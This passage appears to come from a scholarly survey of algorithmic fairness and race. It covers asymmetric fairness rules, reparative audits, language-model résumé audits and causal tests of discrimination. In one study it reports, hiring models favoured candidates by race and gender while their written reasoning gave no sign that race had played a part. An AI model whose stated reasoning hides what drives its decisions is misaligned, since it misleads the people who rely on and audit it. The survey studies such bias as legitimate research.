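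Hanna and colleagues object mainly to exchanging one racial group for another, whereas Wang objects to exchanging race for gender, age or disability. One well-known benchmark for language models starts from 16 documented stereotypes, such as the idea that women do not belong in science and engineering. To enlarge the dataset, its makers applied every stereotype to every group on their list, which produced sentences saying that Asians do not belong in science and engineering, close to the reverse of the usual stereotype. Similarly, Wang thinks it can be harmful for a system to associate Asian people with being good at maths, but sees no such harm in making the same association for women.

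Another test in Wang's paper checks whether a language model's yes-or-no decisions change with a person's age, gender or race. It treats approving a loan and accepting a date as the same kind of decision. Refusing someone a loan because of their sex is discrimination, but most people choose whom to date partly by sex, and this is widely accepted.

Wang draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who attacked what he called the Oppression Symmetry Thesis, the idea that class, race and gender oppression are all alike. Mills argued that they differ in their causes and in the moral claims they support. For example, American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but hardly ever by gender, because men and women mostly live together. A lender that uses addresses is therefore much more likely to disadvantage Black applicants than women.

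Wang concludes only that researchers should justify applying a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another. This is sometimes easy, since a wage gap means much the same for women as for disabled people.

One can accept Wang's argument without accepting asymmetric rules. The dissimilarity index, for example, treats white and Black residents symmetrically, yet it is useful for measuring racial separation and nearly useless for measuring separation between men and women. Conversely, a rule that protects only the lower-ranked group could apply to race, gender and disability alike, once someone specifies which group ranks lower in each case.

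Neither criticism seems to have changed the field's habits much. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) reviewed 45 software-engineering surveys of fairness research. All 45 defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. The 25 articles they reviewed from law, sociology and neighbouring fields put more weight on history and power.

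### Procedures in which direction counts

Several authors have proposed replacing parity, or adding something to it, and their proposals differ in what an auditor would actually have to do.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that a tool raises a problem of racial equity when it harms a minority group more than it benefits that group. The harms include those to people the tool never scored, such as the children of someone in jail. They also include harms from correct predictions, because jailing a parent hurts the children whether or not that parent would have reoffended. Huq therefore thinks false positive rates, the focus of the COMPAS dispute, are the wrong thing to equalise. A gap in detention rates is at best evidence of a problem, since it doesn't measure how much safer the detentions made anyone.

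Huq's test can lead to different cut-offs for different groups. For serious violent crime, the direct harm is so large that the side effects hardly matter, and one cut-off is enough. For minor offences, the side effects may be as large as the direct ones, and Huq argues that they are worse in Black communities. A judge should then require a higher risk of reoffending before detaining a Black defendant.

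A loan is a benefit, so the lending version runs the other way. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth $10,000 to a household and a default costs it $15,000. If p is the chance of repayment, the loan helps the household on average when

10,000p > 15,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 60 percent. Now suppose that each repaid loan to a Black household is worth another $5,000 to other Black residents, perhaps because the borrower's business hires them, and that loans to white households have no such side effect. The left side becomes 15,000p, and the cut-off for Black applicants falls to 50 percent. If each default also costs the neighbours $7,500, because repossessed homes drag down prices, the cut-off returns to 60 percent. The result depends entirely on side effects that lenders rarely measure. Huq admits that collecting such data would be a massive task, but thinks that ignorance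 of the costs has helped to keep them high.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, generalise the idea by calling the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification. By this definition, using a perfectly accurate algorithm can be discriminatory. If a company promotes fewer Black employees because of prejudice, a program that predicts promotions will correctly predict fewer for Black applicants, and a company that hires based on those predictions will hire fewer of them. Car insurance premiums can also be discriminatory when they match customers' expected claims, which is the standard insurers usually use to judge fairness. If Black drivers are poorer on average and file more small claims as a result, accurate premiums make them poorer still.

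Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, distinguishes formal fairness, which examines a single decision, from substantive fairness, which examines the conditions around it. Green proposes three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Does a gap in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and do the decisions deepen that hierarchy?
2. Look for reforms upstream and downstream of the decision. Upstream reforms shrink the gap before anyone applies. Downstream reforms make a refusal less damaging.
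3. Work out whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

If the answer to both questions in step 1 is no, Green accepts the ordinary parity measures. In lending, an upstream reform might be to count years of on-time rent payments as evidence of creditworthiness, and a downstream reform might be to make renting secure enough that people have less need for a mortgage. An algorithm could then find families who qualify for help with a deposit. Green's own example is bail. Some places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase.

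Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They want developers to design systems that expose and undo existing harms, and to abandon systems that cannot. A reparative audit of lending could begin by estimating how many creditworthy Black applicants the town's lenders turned away in the past. If the estimate were 2,000 and a lender made 200 extra loans a year, making up the shortfall would take ten years, so this proposal, unlike the others, could have an end date.

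Chatbots need a different kind of test because they answer questions instead of approving applications. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. Questions in one set ask whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither. For management analysts, the answer marked correct is Black Americans.

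DiffAware is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group on the other questions. If a bank's chatbot correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where groups should be treated differently, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 where they should not, its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A chatbot that always treated groups alike would pass any test based on swapping one group for another, but its DiffAware score would be 0.

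When Wang and colleagues ran the questions in late 2024, two models that were nearly perfect on older fairness tests seldom scored above 0.75. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in almost every case. Some models withdrew correct facts, such as which sex was overrepresented in an occupation. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. All ten models in that study did better when they had to identify the difference before deciding.

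Applied to the two lenders, the proposals give quite different verdicts.

| Procedure | What an auditor would measure | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap in approval rates | Fails | Fails |
| Huq | Benefits minus costs for Black residents | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Kassam and Marino | Whether refusals add to racial stratification | Discriminatory | Not racially discriminatory |
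| Green | Whether the gap reflects and deepens a hierarchy | Needs wider reform | Goes on to a parity test and fails |
| Algorithmic reparation | Progress in making up for past exclusion | Adds to the shortfall | Reduces it |

The wording of Huq's test lets Ash pass, even though that result looks wrong. Most of Ash's loans to Black applicants go to people who repay, so Black residents are better off with Ash than with no lender. Huq discusses policies like this, which help both groups but help the majority more, and would usually keep them while adding a measure to offset the growing gap. An auditor who compared Ash with a lender that treated both groups equally would find a large loss for Black residents. Kassam and Marino's definition also depends on this choice of comparison, because harm is always relative to something.

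Birch can still fail an audit under an asymmetric method such as Green's procedure. The gap there neither reflects nor deepens the racial hierarchy, so the auditor then applies the ordinary measures, which Birch fails.

### Objections to asymmetric rules

Birch refuses 350 white applicants who would have repaid. These applicants may have done nothing to cause the racial wealth gap, and some may be poor. Many people think a lender owes each applicant the same treatment, whatever has happened to the applicant's group.

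The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a related objection to Huq in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that an institution generally cannot make up for treating some members of a group unfairly by benefiting other members. If Ash wrongly refuses a Black applicant, a grant to another Black family does not make up for the refusal. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. This seems to concede a good deal, because a practice could then pass their test and still be unfair to someone.

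Huq's better reply is that different cut-offs can come from a single principle. The lender approves any loan whose benefits exceed its costs, and the cut-offs differ only because the side effects of lending differ between racial groups. But the lender would still be using race to guess at side effects that vary within each group. Huq acknowledges that a cut-off based on economic disadvantage might sometimes achieve much the same result.

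A second difficulty is that a group's rank depends on the setting, as Zou and Cheryan's two scales show for Black and Asian Americans. Rankings also differ between countries, and in India caste may matter more than race. Kassam and Marino limit their argument to race in the United States for this reason. For Black and white borrowers, the figures on wealth and income all show that Black borrowers are worse off. Where the evidence does not show which group is worse off, a symmetric measure is the sensible default.

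Someone also has to decide who is disadvantaged, and people disagree about it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants in total. They read about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or courts decide on bail. Depending on the version, it favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups or treated everyone equally. The descriptions did not name these groups.

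Participants of every political leaning and background approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed in the same way. Lima and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that the system had a history of injustice made no difference.

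Defenders of asymmetric rules can answer that symmetric rules also require someone to choose which groups to compare, but listing groups is a smaller step than ranking them. In practice, an official who believed that white Americans were now the main victims of discrimination could also take Kassam and Marino's test, put white people in the protected position, and use it to defend Ash. Symmetric rules are much harder to reverse in this way, which may be the best argument for keeping them.

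The experiments also suggest that asymmetric rules could provoke a backlash, although they measured opinions about imaginary algorithms, not how people would respond to real ones. Special treatment might also reinforce stigma if people assume its beneficiaries could not have succeeded otherwise. Green partly answers these concerns with reforms that shrink the gap before people apply or make a refusal less damaging. These reforms do not require the lender to apply different rules to different races, but they are slower, and a lender cannot carry out most of them alone.

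### Language models that prefer Black candidates

Recent résumé audits of language models have found real cases that resemble Birch, although earlier studies of hiring mostly found preferences for white applicants. The audits work like the hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues, with a model in place of the employers.

The direction of bias varies. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that models which match résumés to job descriptions preferred white-associated names in 85 percent of their tests. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An audit that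 compared Black and white candidates without separating men from women could miss much of this pattern.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the opposite racial preference in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They tested both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. A simple instruction to avoid bias seemed to work with short, artificial prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign that race had played a part.

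Under a parity measure, all these results are the same kind of failure. On the status view, a model that favours Black candidates is less harmful than one that favours white candidates by the same amount, and it might offset discrimination elsewhere, as Birch offsets Ash. This argument is sound within its limits, but it is a weak reason to leave the models unchanged.

Nobody chose the size of the preference, which at its largest exceeded the preference for white names that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers. The preference also may not help the people whom discrimination hurt. Human discrimination was concentrated in a minority of companies, and a Black applicant rejected by one of them gains nothing if a model favours somebody else at another company.

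The preference for Black candidates is also unstable. It appeared when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic, but An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in models of about the same generation. If a company tolerated a bias because it helped Black candidates, the next version of the model could hurt them. Developers have since replaced all the audited models, so new tests are needed to determine the direction of any bias in current ones.

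Human review may not correct an AI system's racial bias, whichever race the system favours. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates of different races. They chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

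A symmetric measure is useful for detecting gaps, since a gap in either direction is a reason to investigate. But deciding how harmful the gap is, and which group's rate to change, requires knowing which group it favors. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to below 2.5 percent in every test by removing information about race and gender from the models' internal calculations, but an employer could also close it by rejecting more Black candidates. Auditors can reveal this with almost no extra work by publishing each group's rate before and after the change, instead of only the gap.

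## What "because of race" means in a causal test

Knowing which group a gap favours does not show what caused it. American law forbids many decisions made "because of" race, and Xiang (2021) suggests that causal methods could bring fairness research into line with that wording. In a causal test, an analyst works out whether one applicant would have received a different decision if their race had been different. This looks simple on the attribute view, where race can change while the rest of the person stays the same, but it is harder to say what would have to change if race is a social position.

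A hypothetical company scores job applicants by postcode and college but does not record race. As in the segregation example, Hill is a mostly white neighbourhood and River is a mostly Black one. Westfield is a mostly white college, and Eastfield is a historically Black one.

| | Westfield | Eastfield |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 80 | 65 |
| River | 70 | 55 |

The company interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Dana, a Black applicant from River who went to Eastfield, scores 55 and gets no interview. Did Dana lose the interview because of race?

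### Changing the label or changing the life

The simplest causal test is the flip test. The analyst changes the race value, leaves everything else alone and runs the program again. Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, defines fairness this way:

f(x) = f(Tx)

Here f(x) is the program's output for applicant x, and T switches the sensitive attributes, such as race and gender, while holding "merit features" such as education and experience fixed. The average size of the difference between f(x) and f(Tx) is the program's violation score. Singh adds a penalty for such differences during training. On four artificial datasets, the penalty removed more than 90 percent of the violation and lowered accuracy by around 5 percent.

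The company's program passes with a violation of zero, because it never reads race. So does any program that satisfies fairness through unawareness.

One of Singh's datasets shows how much the flip test can miss. In it, belonging to one gender raises a person's education and skill scores. Singh's coefficients imply that gender adds 0.50 directly to the log-odds of employment, the scale on which this kind of program adds up its inputs, and up to 0.70 more through education and skill (0.6 × 0.70 + 8 × 0.035). The penalty cut the violation by 93 percent, but the violation measures only the smaller, direct effect. Singh acknowledges this limitation and accepts it because the method can then work without a diagram of what causes what.

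Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, does need such a diagram. It requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for background factors that race did not cause, and the subscript A←a′ means "if race had been a′". The analyst uses what is known about Dana to estimate U, changes Dana's race, and recalculates everything that race affects in the diagram. The program then scores the result. The decision is fair to Dana if the change of race does not alter its probability.

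| What race affects in the diagram | Dana's details if white | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither postcode nor college | River, Eastfield | 55 |
| Postcode only | Hill, Eastfield | 65 |
| College only | River, Westfield | 70 |
| Both | Hill, Westfield | 80 |

The company passes only under the assumptions in the top row, which are hard to believe in a segregated city. The table gives one answer per row, whereas a real analysis would give probabilities. But the verdict would still depend on the diagram, and the company's data alone would rarely show which diagram is right.

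### Can the same applicant have another race?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the idea that discrimination is the causal effect of race. The argument starts from statisticians' usual definition of a cause as a treatment that the same unit could either receive or not receive. A patient, for example, is the same person whether or not they take a pill. Many statisticians say race is not a cause in this sense, because nobody can change a person's race just before a decision.

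Kohler-Hausmann thinks the test would fail even without this practical obstacle, because race has shaped Dana's schooling, home and treatment by other people since birth. To isolate the effect of race, an analyst has to remove all of these influences, which leaves only skin colour or some other bodily sign. But if race is a social category, those signs matter only because of the history attached to them, so the analyst has isolated something other than race.

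Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how a country would differ if it were German instead of Uruguayan but kept the same history, language and institutions. There is no Germanness separate from these things to change. Similarly, the flip test turns Dana into a white graduate of a historically Black college who lives in River. Such people exist, but they are unusual and probably got there by a different path. Counterfactual fairness can change the path too, but then it compares Dana with someone whose life has been different.

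A defender of causal tests can point out that changing an ordinary cause can also change much else about a person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger gives the example of smoking. A lifelong smoker might have been a very different person without cigarettes, yet researchers can still find out whether smoking made people ill. This is a good answer to the complaint that too much else would change, but it does not address the complaint that schooling and housing are part of race. The analyst needs race and college to be separate things, as smoking and lung disease clearly are.

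Whether Dana's postcode is an effect of race or part of it depends on the theory of race. A "thin" constructionist holds that society made race important but that a person's own race depends only on appearance and ancestry. The postcode is then an effect of race, and counterfactual fairness makes sense. A "thick" constructionist counts social facts such as housing and schooling as part of a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann writes as if the objection applied to everyone who thinks society created racial categories, but a thin constructionist can accept this history and still use the causal diagram. The objection depends on something close to the stronger claim that rank defines race, which American history alone does not establish.

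Kohler-Hausmann's second argument, which does not depend on the strong claim, is that a causal finding becomes a finding of discrimination only when combined with a moral judgement. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. Suppose the shopkeeper would have charged him without the make-up. If a shopkeeper instead charged only customers with freckles, a causal statement about freckles would be just as true. People call the first case discrimination because of what they know about the position of Black and white Americans, and because they think it wrong to act on that difference.

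That judgement can be controversial. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance as a white applicant and more than a 95 percent chance as an African American one. Kohler-Hausmann replies that, even if the figures are right, they do not settle whether Harvard wronged him. Someone who thinks any racial preference is wrong will find this reply evasive, but they too are relying on a moral view as well as the figures.

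### What a recruiter perceives

An analyst cannot change a person's race, so in 2011 the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed changing the race that a decision-maker perceives. Hiring experiments with invented names, such as the one by Kline and colleagues, fit this description. The unit is the recruiter, and the treatment is the recruiter's perception of the applicant's race.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the recruiter still does not see two identical candidates. If two résumés list a high-school diploma, a recruiter who knows that the city's Black schools receive less money may read the Black candidate's diploma as a weaker qualification. A researcher could list a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but that would suggest an unusual history for the Black candidate.

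*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops this objection with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows two groups of people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. One group sees her with a pointed hat and warts, and the other sees her without them. If the hat and warts only make viewers apply the label "witch", both groups have seen the same act. But if they bring to mind occult powers, the first group has seen a witch cast a spell and the second has seen a woman talking to herself. The researcher has to know what the category means to the viewers before deciding what the experiment compares.

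Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the arrestees faced the same charges and had the same number of earlier arrests. The researchers concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging. But police are more likely to arrest Black Americans, so a clean record may suggest more about a Black arrestee's conduct than about a white one's. Matching arrestees by place of arrest has a similar drawback. If police arrest both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, a prosecutor may find the white arrestee's presence surprising but not the Black arrestee's.

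Matching two people on paper therefore makes them alike in one respect and different in another. An analyst still has to choose which facts to match, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a choice about who deserves the same treatment. In the company's case, matching a white and a Black applicant on college amounts to judging that Eastfield graduates deserve the same response whatever their race.

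This gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Two people with different ideas of fairness could reach opposite conclusions from the same charging data, and a court may prefer a method that seems less open to opinion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that researchers already use this freedom whenever they choose what to control for, but seldom defend the choice. That seems right, though it makes the disagreement visible without resolving it.

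The argument about perception also applies less directly to software. The company's program has only two inputs and a table of points, with no background beliefs about who usually lives in River. An analyst can give it two files that are identical except for one entry, so the flip test is well defined for this program even if "Dana, but white" does not describe a well-defined person. A language model that reads whole résumés is more like the recruiter, because a name at the top could change how it weighs the rest of the page.

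### When a correlate of race counts as race

The company never looks at race, but it takes ten points off for River and fifteen for Eastfield. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, tries to explain when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu defends a thick constructivism, in which belonging to a race means occupying a social position that society assigns by bodily traits. A set of statistical regularities makes up that position, so in Hu's view anyone who acts on those regularities is acting on race.

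On this account, if worse-funded neighbourhoods and separate colleges are part of what it is to be Black in this city, the company marks Dana down because of race, even though the file has no race column. The analyst doesn't have to trace how much of the penalty "flows from" race, because race is not a separate cause behind the postcode.

On Hu's account, correlates of race that a statistician might treat alike can also differ in whether using them counts as acting on race. Suppose a brand of trainers happened to predict race better than postcode does, but owning them was no part of anyone's social position. A program that used the brand would not be acting on race in Hu's sense, even though it might reject just as many Black applicants as one that used postcode.

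Two difficulties remain. The first is that a white applicant from River also loses ten points, and it sounds odd to say that the company treated that person as Black. A supporter could reply that a rule can act on race and still harm others, as literacy tests in the segregated South kept some poor white people from voting. The second is that the account counts so much as acting on race. Low income and low wealth surely belong to the position that Hu describes, so a bank that asks about income would be acting on race. That may be true, but most people would then want to know which ways of acting on race are wrong, which takes a further argument.

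Lawyers call a variable that stands in for race a proxy, but they have not agreed on a definition. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds two concerns in American cases. A variable may be functionally equivalent to race, so that a decision-maker can use it to disguise discrimination. Or it may be so highly correlated with race that it produces unequal results.

The two can give different results for the company. River has only slightly more Black than white residents, so living there is weak evidence of a person's race. Yet most of the city's Black residents live there and few of its white residents do, so a penalty for River affects a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. If 95 percent of Eastfield's graduates are Black, its name is much closer to being equivalent to race.

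Courts have not applied either idea consistently. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, they have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race but declined to do so for pending criminal charges and some hairstyles closely associated with Black people. Programmers now decide by intuition what counts as a proxy, often without explaining their choices.

Some technical methods try to avoid the definition by removing the racial component from every input. The article argues that this assumes race can be separated from its proxies, even though officials used facts such as ancestry and birthplace to assign people to races. For example, the judges who considered Bhagat Singh Thind's citizenship asked about his caste, "blood" and birthplace. Other methods look only at outcomes, but somebody then has to decide how large a racial difference is acceptable.

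A third approach is based on motive. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* explains that American constitutional law forbids a government body to adopt a neutral-looking rule specifically because the rule will harm a racial group. A public employer would violate this principle if it penalised Eastfield, or used the trainers, in order to keep Black applicants out. But if software learned the Eastfield penalty from records of past hires, nobody chose it for its racial effect, so the penalty passes the motive test. On Hu's account, the verdict is the same in both cases.

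### Pulling out one stick

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offer a less radical response in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016). They agree that race has many parts, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and names. A researcher cannot change all of them but can change one and measure the effect.

This is easy to do with the company's program. Changing Dana's college to Westfield adds 15 points, and changing the postcode to Hill adds 10. Either change alone would get Dana an interview. Sen and Wasow's approach therefore finds a racial effect that the flip test misses, without needing a diagram of Dana's life.

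Kohler-Hausmann replies that the sticks may depend on one another, so that pulling one out changes what the others do. Suppose a different program scored a Westfield graduate from River at 75 instead of 70, and an Eastfield graduate from Hill at 75 instead of 65. Attending Eastfield would then lower the score by 5 points in Hill and 20 in River. The college stick would have no single effect, and adding up the separate effects would not give the effect of the bundle. An analyst can find this out by testing combinations, which is practical with software but very expensive with human recruiters.

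Kohler-Hausmann's reply is more serious for large reforms than for small tests. Sending a few altered files to one company does not change what a college means in that city, but integrating every college would, so the results of the small test might no longer apply.

### Cues, controls and wages

Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, turns some of these ideas into an economic model. An employer sees a set of facts X about an applicant, such as clothes, accent, address and college. From these the employer forms an impression of race, r(X), which runs from 0 for "most white" to 1 for "most Black". The employer then chooses the action a with the highest value of

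U(a, r(X), X)

X appears twice because the same fact can affect the decision in two ways. A recruiter may infer something about Dana's training from "Eastfield," and may also take it as a sign that Dana is Black. Rose counts only the second effect, acting on perceived race, as racial discrimination, whether the recruiter acts out of dislike or guesses about Dana based on beliefs about Black people in general. Since both effects come from one word on a résumé, we can't separate them by looking only at the recruiter's decision.

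Rose describes two ways around this problem. A researcher can look for a cue that changes perceived race but should not otherwise matter to the decision, such as a name in a hiring experiment. Or a researcher can identify what ought to matter and compare people who are equal in that respect. For instance, Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello compared the penalties that Florida police gave to drivers caught at the same speed. Both methods depend on a judgement about what should matter. A driver's manner might affect a police officer, but Goncalves and Mello assume that, without discrimination, it would not produce a racial gap.

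The model also shows a fault in the common practice of adding controls to compare Black and white workers who are alike in more and more respects, then treating any remaining gap as a sign of discrimination. Rose tried this with survey data on 1,905 Americans who were around thirty in 2011, controlling for sex, birth year, region, education and aptitude scores. Interviewers had noted each person's skin shade, and listeners had guessed the person's race from a recording.

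| Black-white difference in | Before controls | After controls | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log wages | 0.248 | 0.047 | 81% |
| Share of listeners who heard a Black speaker | 28.4 points | 11.1 points | 61% |
| Skin shade (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.29 | 4.10 | 5% |

Before controls, Black workers earned about 22 percent less than white workers (a gap of 0.248 in log wages). The controls removed most of that gap, but also most of the difference in how people sounded. The usual reading is that skills explain the part of the gap that was removed, but the remaining comparison was largely between Black and white workers whom an employer might perceive as less different.

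Rose corrects for this by dividing the wage gap by the difference in the cue. If employers judged race entirely by speech, adding the controls would reduce the corrected gap from 0.248/0.284 = 0.87 to 0.047/0.111 = 0.42, so the controls would explain about half of the gap instead of four-fifths. If employers judged race entirely by skin shade, the correction would hardly matter.

Neither assumption is realistic, as Rose says, and the wage gap after controls is small enough to be due to chance. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much discrimination there is, but they do show that a gap that shrinks after controls has more than one explanation.

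Courts face the same difficulty. In a 2015 case about police in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops. Kohler-Hausmann recounts that the judge found the analysis unconvincing partly because it did not control for factors such as the severity of each driver's conduct. But officers judge severity after seeing the driver, so controlling for their judgement could hide the bias the expert was looking for.

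The company's program uses only postcode and college, so an auditor who compares Black and white applicants with the same postcode and college will always find a gap of exactly zero. The auditor could report this as proof of equal treatment, however large the Eastfield penalty was.

### Race at two levels of detail

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to defend the claim that race itself causes worse treatment. They accept for the sake of argument that names, colleges and addresses are part of race. That assumption conflicts with modularity, the requirement in ordinary causal diagrams that an analyst could change each variable separately. Race and college, for example, cannot both appear in one diagram if changing one means changing the other.

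Their solution is to use two diagrams, one with fine details and one with broad categories. They illustrate it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one diagram, crimson makes the bird peck, and in the other, red does. Both are true. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but this is not a problem, because shade and colour are the same thing described at two levels. They connect the levels with a rule they call an alignment, which sorts crimson and scarlet under "red" and cyan and turquoise under "blue". In the same way, an alignment would sort combinations of appearance, ancestry, schooling and address under racial categories.

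The broad diagram is trustworthy if the choice of details makes no difference. For example, changing the color from crimson to cyan must have the same effect on the bird as changing it from scarlet to turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency and allow it to hold approximately.

Race may well fail this condition. They point out that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would usually change the race that a résumé suggests, but might affect an employer differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". The company's program fails the condition because changing the college moves the score by 15 points, changing the postcode moves it by 10, and changing the first name doesn't move it at all, so no single number is the effect of race on this program. Mossé and colleagues regard it as largely an empirical question whether race groups such details well enough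 to be useful as a cause.

Their framework also separates two easily confused choices, which details belong to race and which details to hold fixed in a test. Kohler-Hausmann describes a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts. In an ordinary diagram, dressing them alike implies that clothing is no part of gender, which is absurd. With two levels, a researcher who believes that a man in a skirt deserves the same chance as a woman in one can dress them alike and still say that clothing is part of gender. An auditor could hold college fixed for Dana on similar grounds without claiming that Eastfield has nothing to do with race.

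The Supreme Court faced such a choice in a 2020 case about an employer who had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Each side believed it had changed only the employee's sex.

Mossé and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "because of race". Attribute discrimination means that Dana would have done better as a member of another race, with racial categories as they are now. Norm discrimination means that Dana would have done better if the categories had been different, for example if nobody had ever segregated the city's colleges. The second meaning fits the status view well, since it attributes Dana's worse outcome to the ranking, but it is much harder to test because there are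 no records of how the city would have turned out without segregation.

Mossé and colleagues use the framework to answer the objection that causal models cannot represent a socially made category. It does not determine which details belong to race or which comparisons are fair, and they do not claim that it does. Like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about both. Much of the remaining disagreement between the two groups is about whether to call the result a causal claim.

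### What the tests measure if race is a status

None of these tests isolates race from the social position that goes with it, but several are still useful if the auditor describes the result accurately.

| Procedure | Result for the company | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the race label | Dana stays at 55 | Whether the program reads the label |
| Counterfactual fairness, with race affecting postcode and college | Dana goes from 55 to 80 | How far past racial sorting reaches the decision, if the diagram is right |
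| Change the college alone | Dana goes from 55 to 70 | How the program responds to one part or sign of race |
| Compare applicants with the same postcode and college | No racial gap | Whether anything besides those two inputs separates the groups |

A program that changes its answer when only the race label changes is using the label, so a failed flip test is strong evidence that race affects its decisions. Passing the test is weak evidence that race has no effect, because the program may have learned the racial ranking from other columns. This asymmetry is important on the status view because the more race has shaped a person's life, the more columns contain information about it.

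Counterfactual fairness can still be used to estimate inherited disadvantage. It suits a thin constructionist best, but a thick constructionist can read the same calculation as a comparison between two social positions instead of two versions of Dana. Either way, the auditor should publish the causal diagram and show how the result changes under other plausible diagrams, as the range from 55 to 80 does here.

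Changing one cue at a time is the most dependable procedure for software. The auditor can repeat it thousands of times, with every combination of cues, without having to imagine a different life for Dana. But the auditor still cannot tell from the results whether a college penalty reflects race or training. To find out, the company would have to compare how well Eastfield and Westfield graduates do the job. If they do it equally well, the 15-point penalty is unjustified, whether or not Eastfield is part of what makes Dana Black. That conclusion depends on the company's performance records, which may be biased because the managers who wrote them also knew or guessed each employee's race.

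## Ignoring race or using it

An auditor can test how a program responds to signs of race, but its designers still have to decide whether race should be among its inputs. Benthall and Haynes think that either choice strengthens the racial ranking. They present this as a dilemma, an argument with two "horns", each of them an unwelcome result:

1. The designers of a system that distributes loans, jobs or medical care either use racial labels or leave them out.
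2. If they leave the labels out, the system learns from the records of an unequal society, and its decisions repeat the inequality.
3. If they use the labels, the system sorts people into categories that are unequal by definition. This strengthens the categories, even if the designers mean to help.
4. Either way, the system helps to keep the ranking in place.

Benthall and Haynes propose avoiding this problem by looking for segregated groups without using racial labels. How much their approach is needed depends on steps 2 and 3. Researchers have tested step 2 by examining systems that leave race out. Step 3 is harder to test because it concerns how people think about race as well as what a system decides.

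### A health-care algorithm without race

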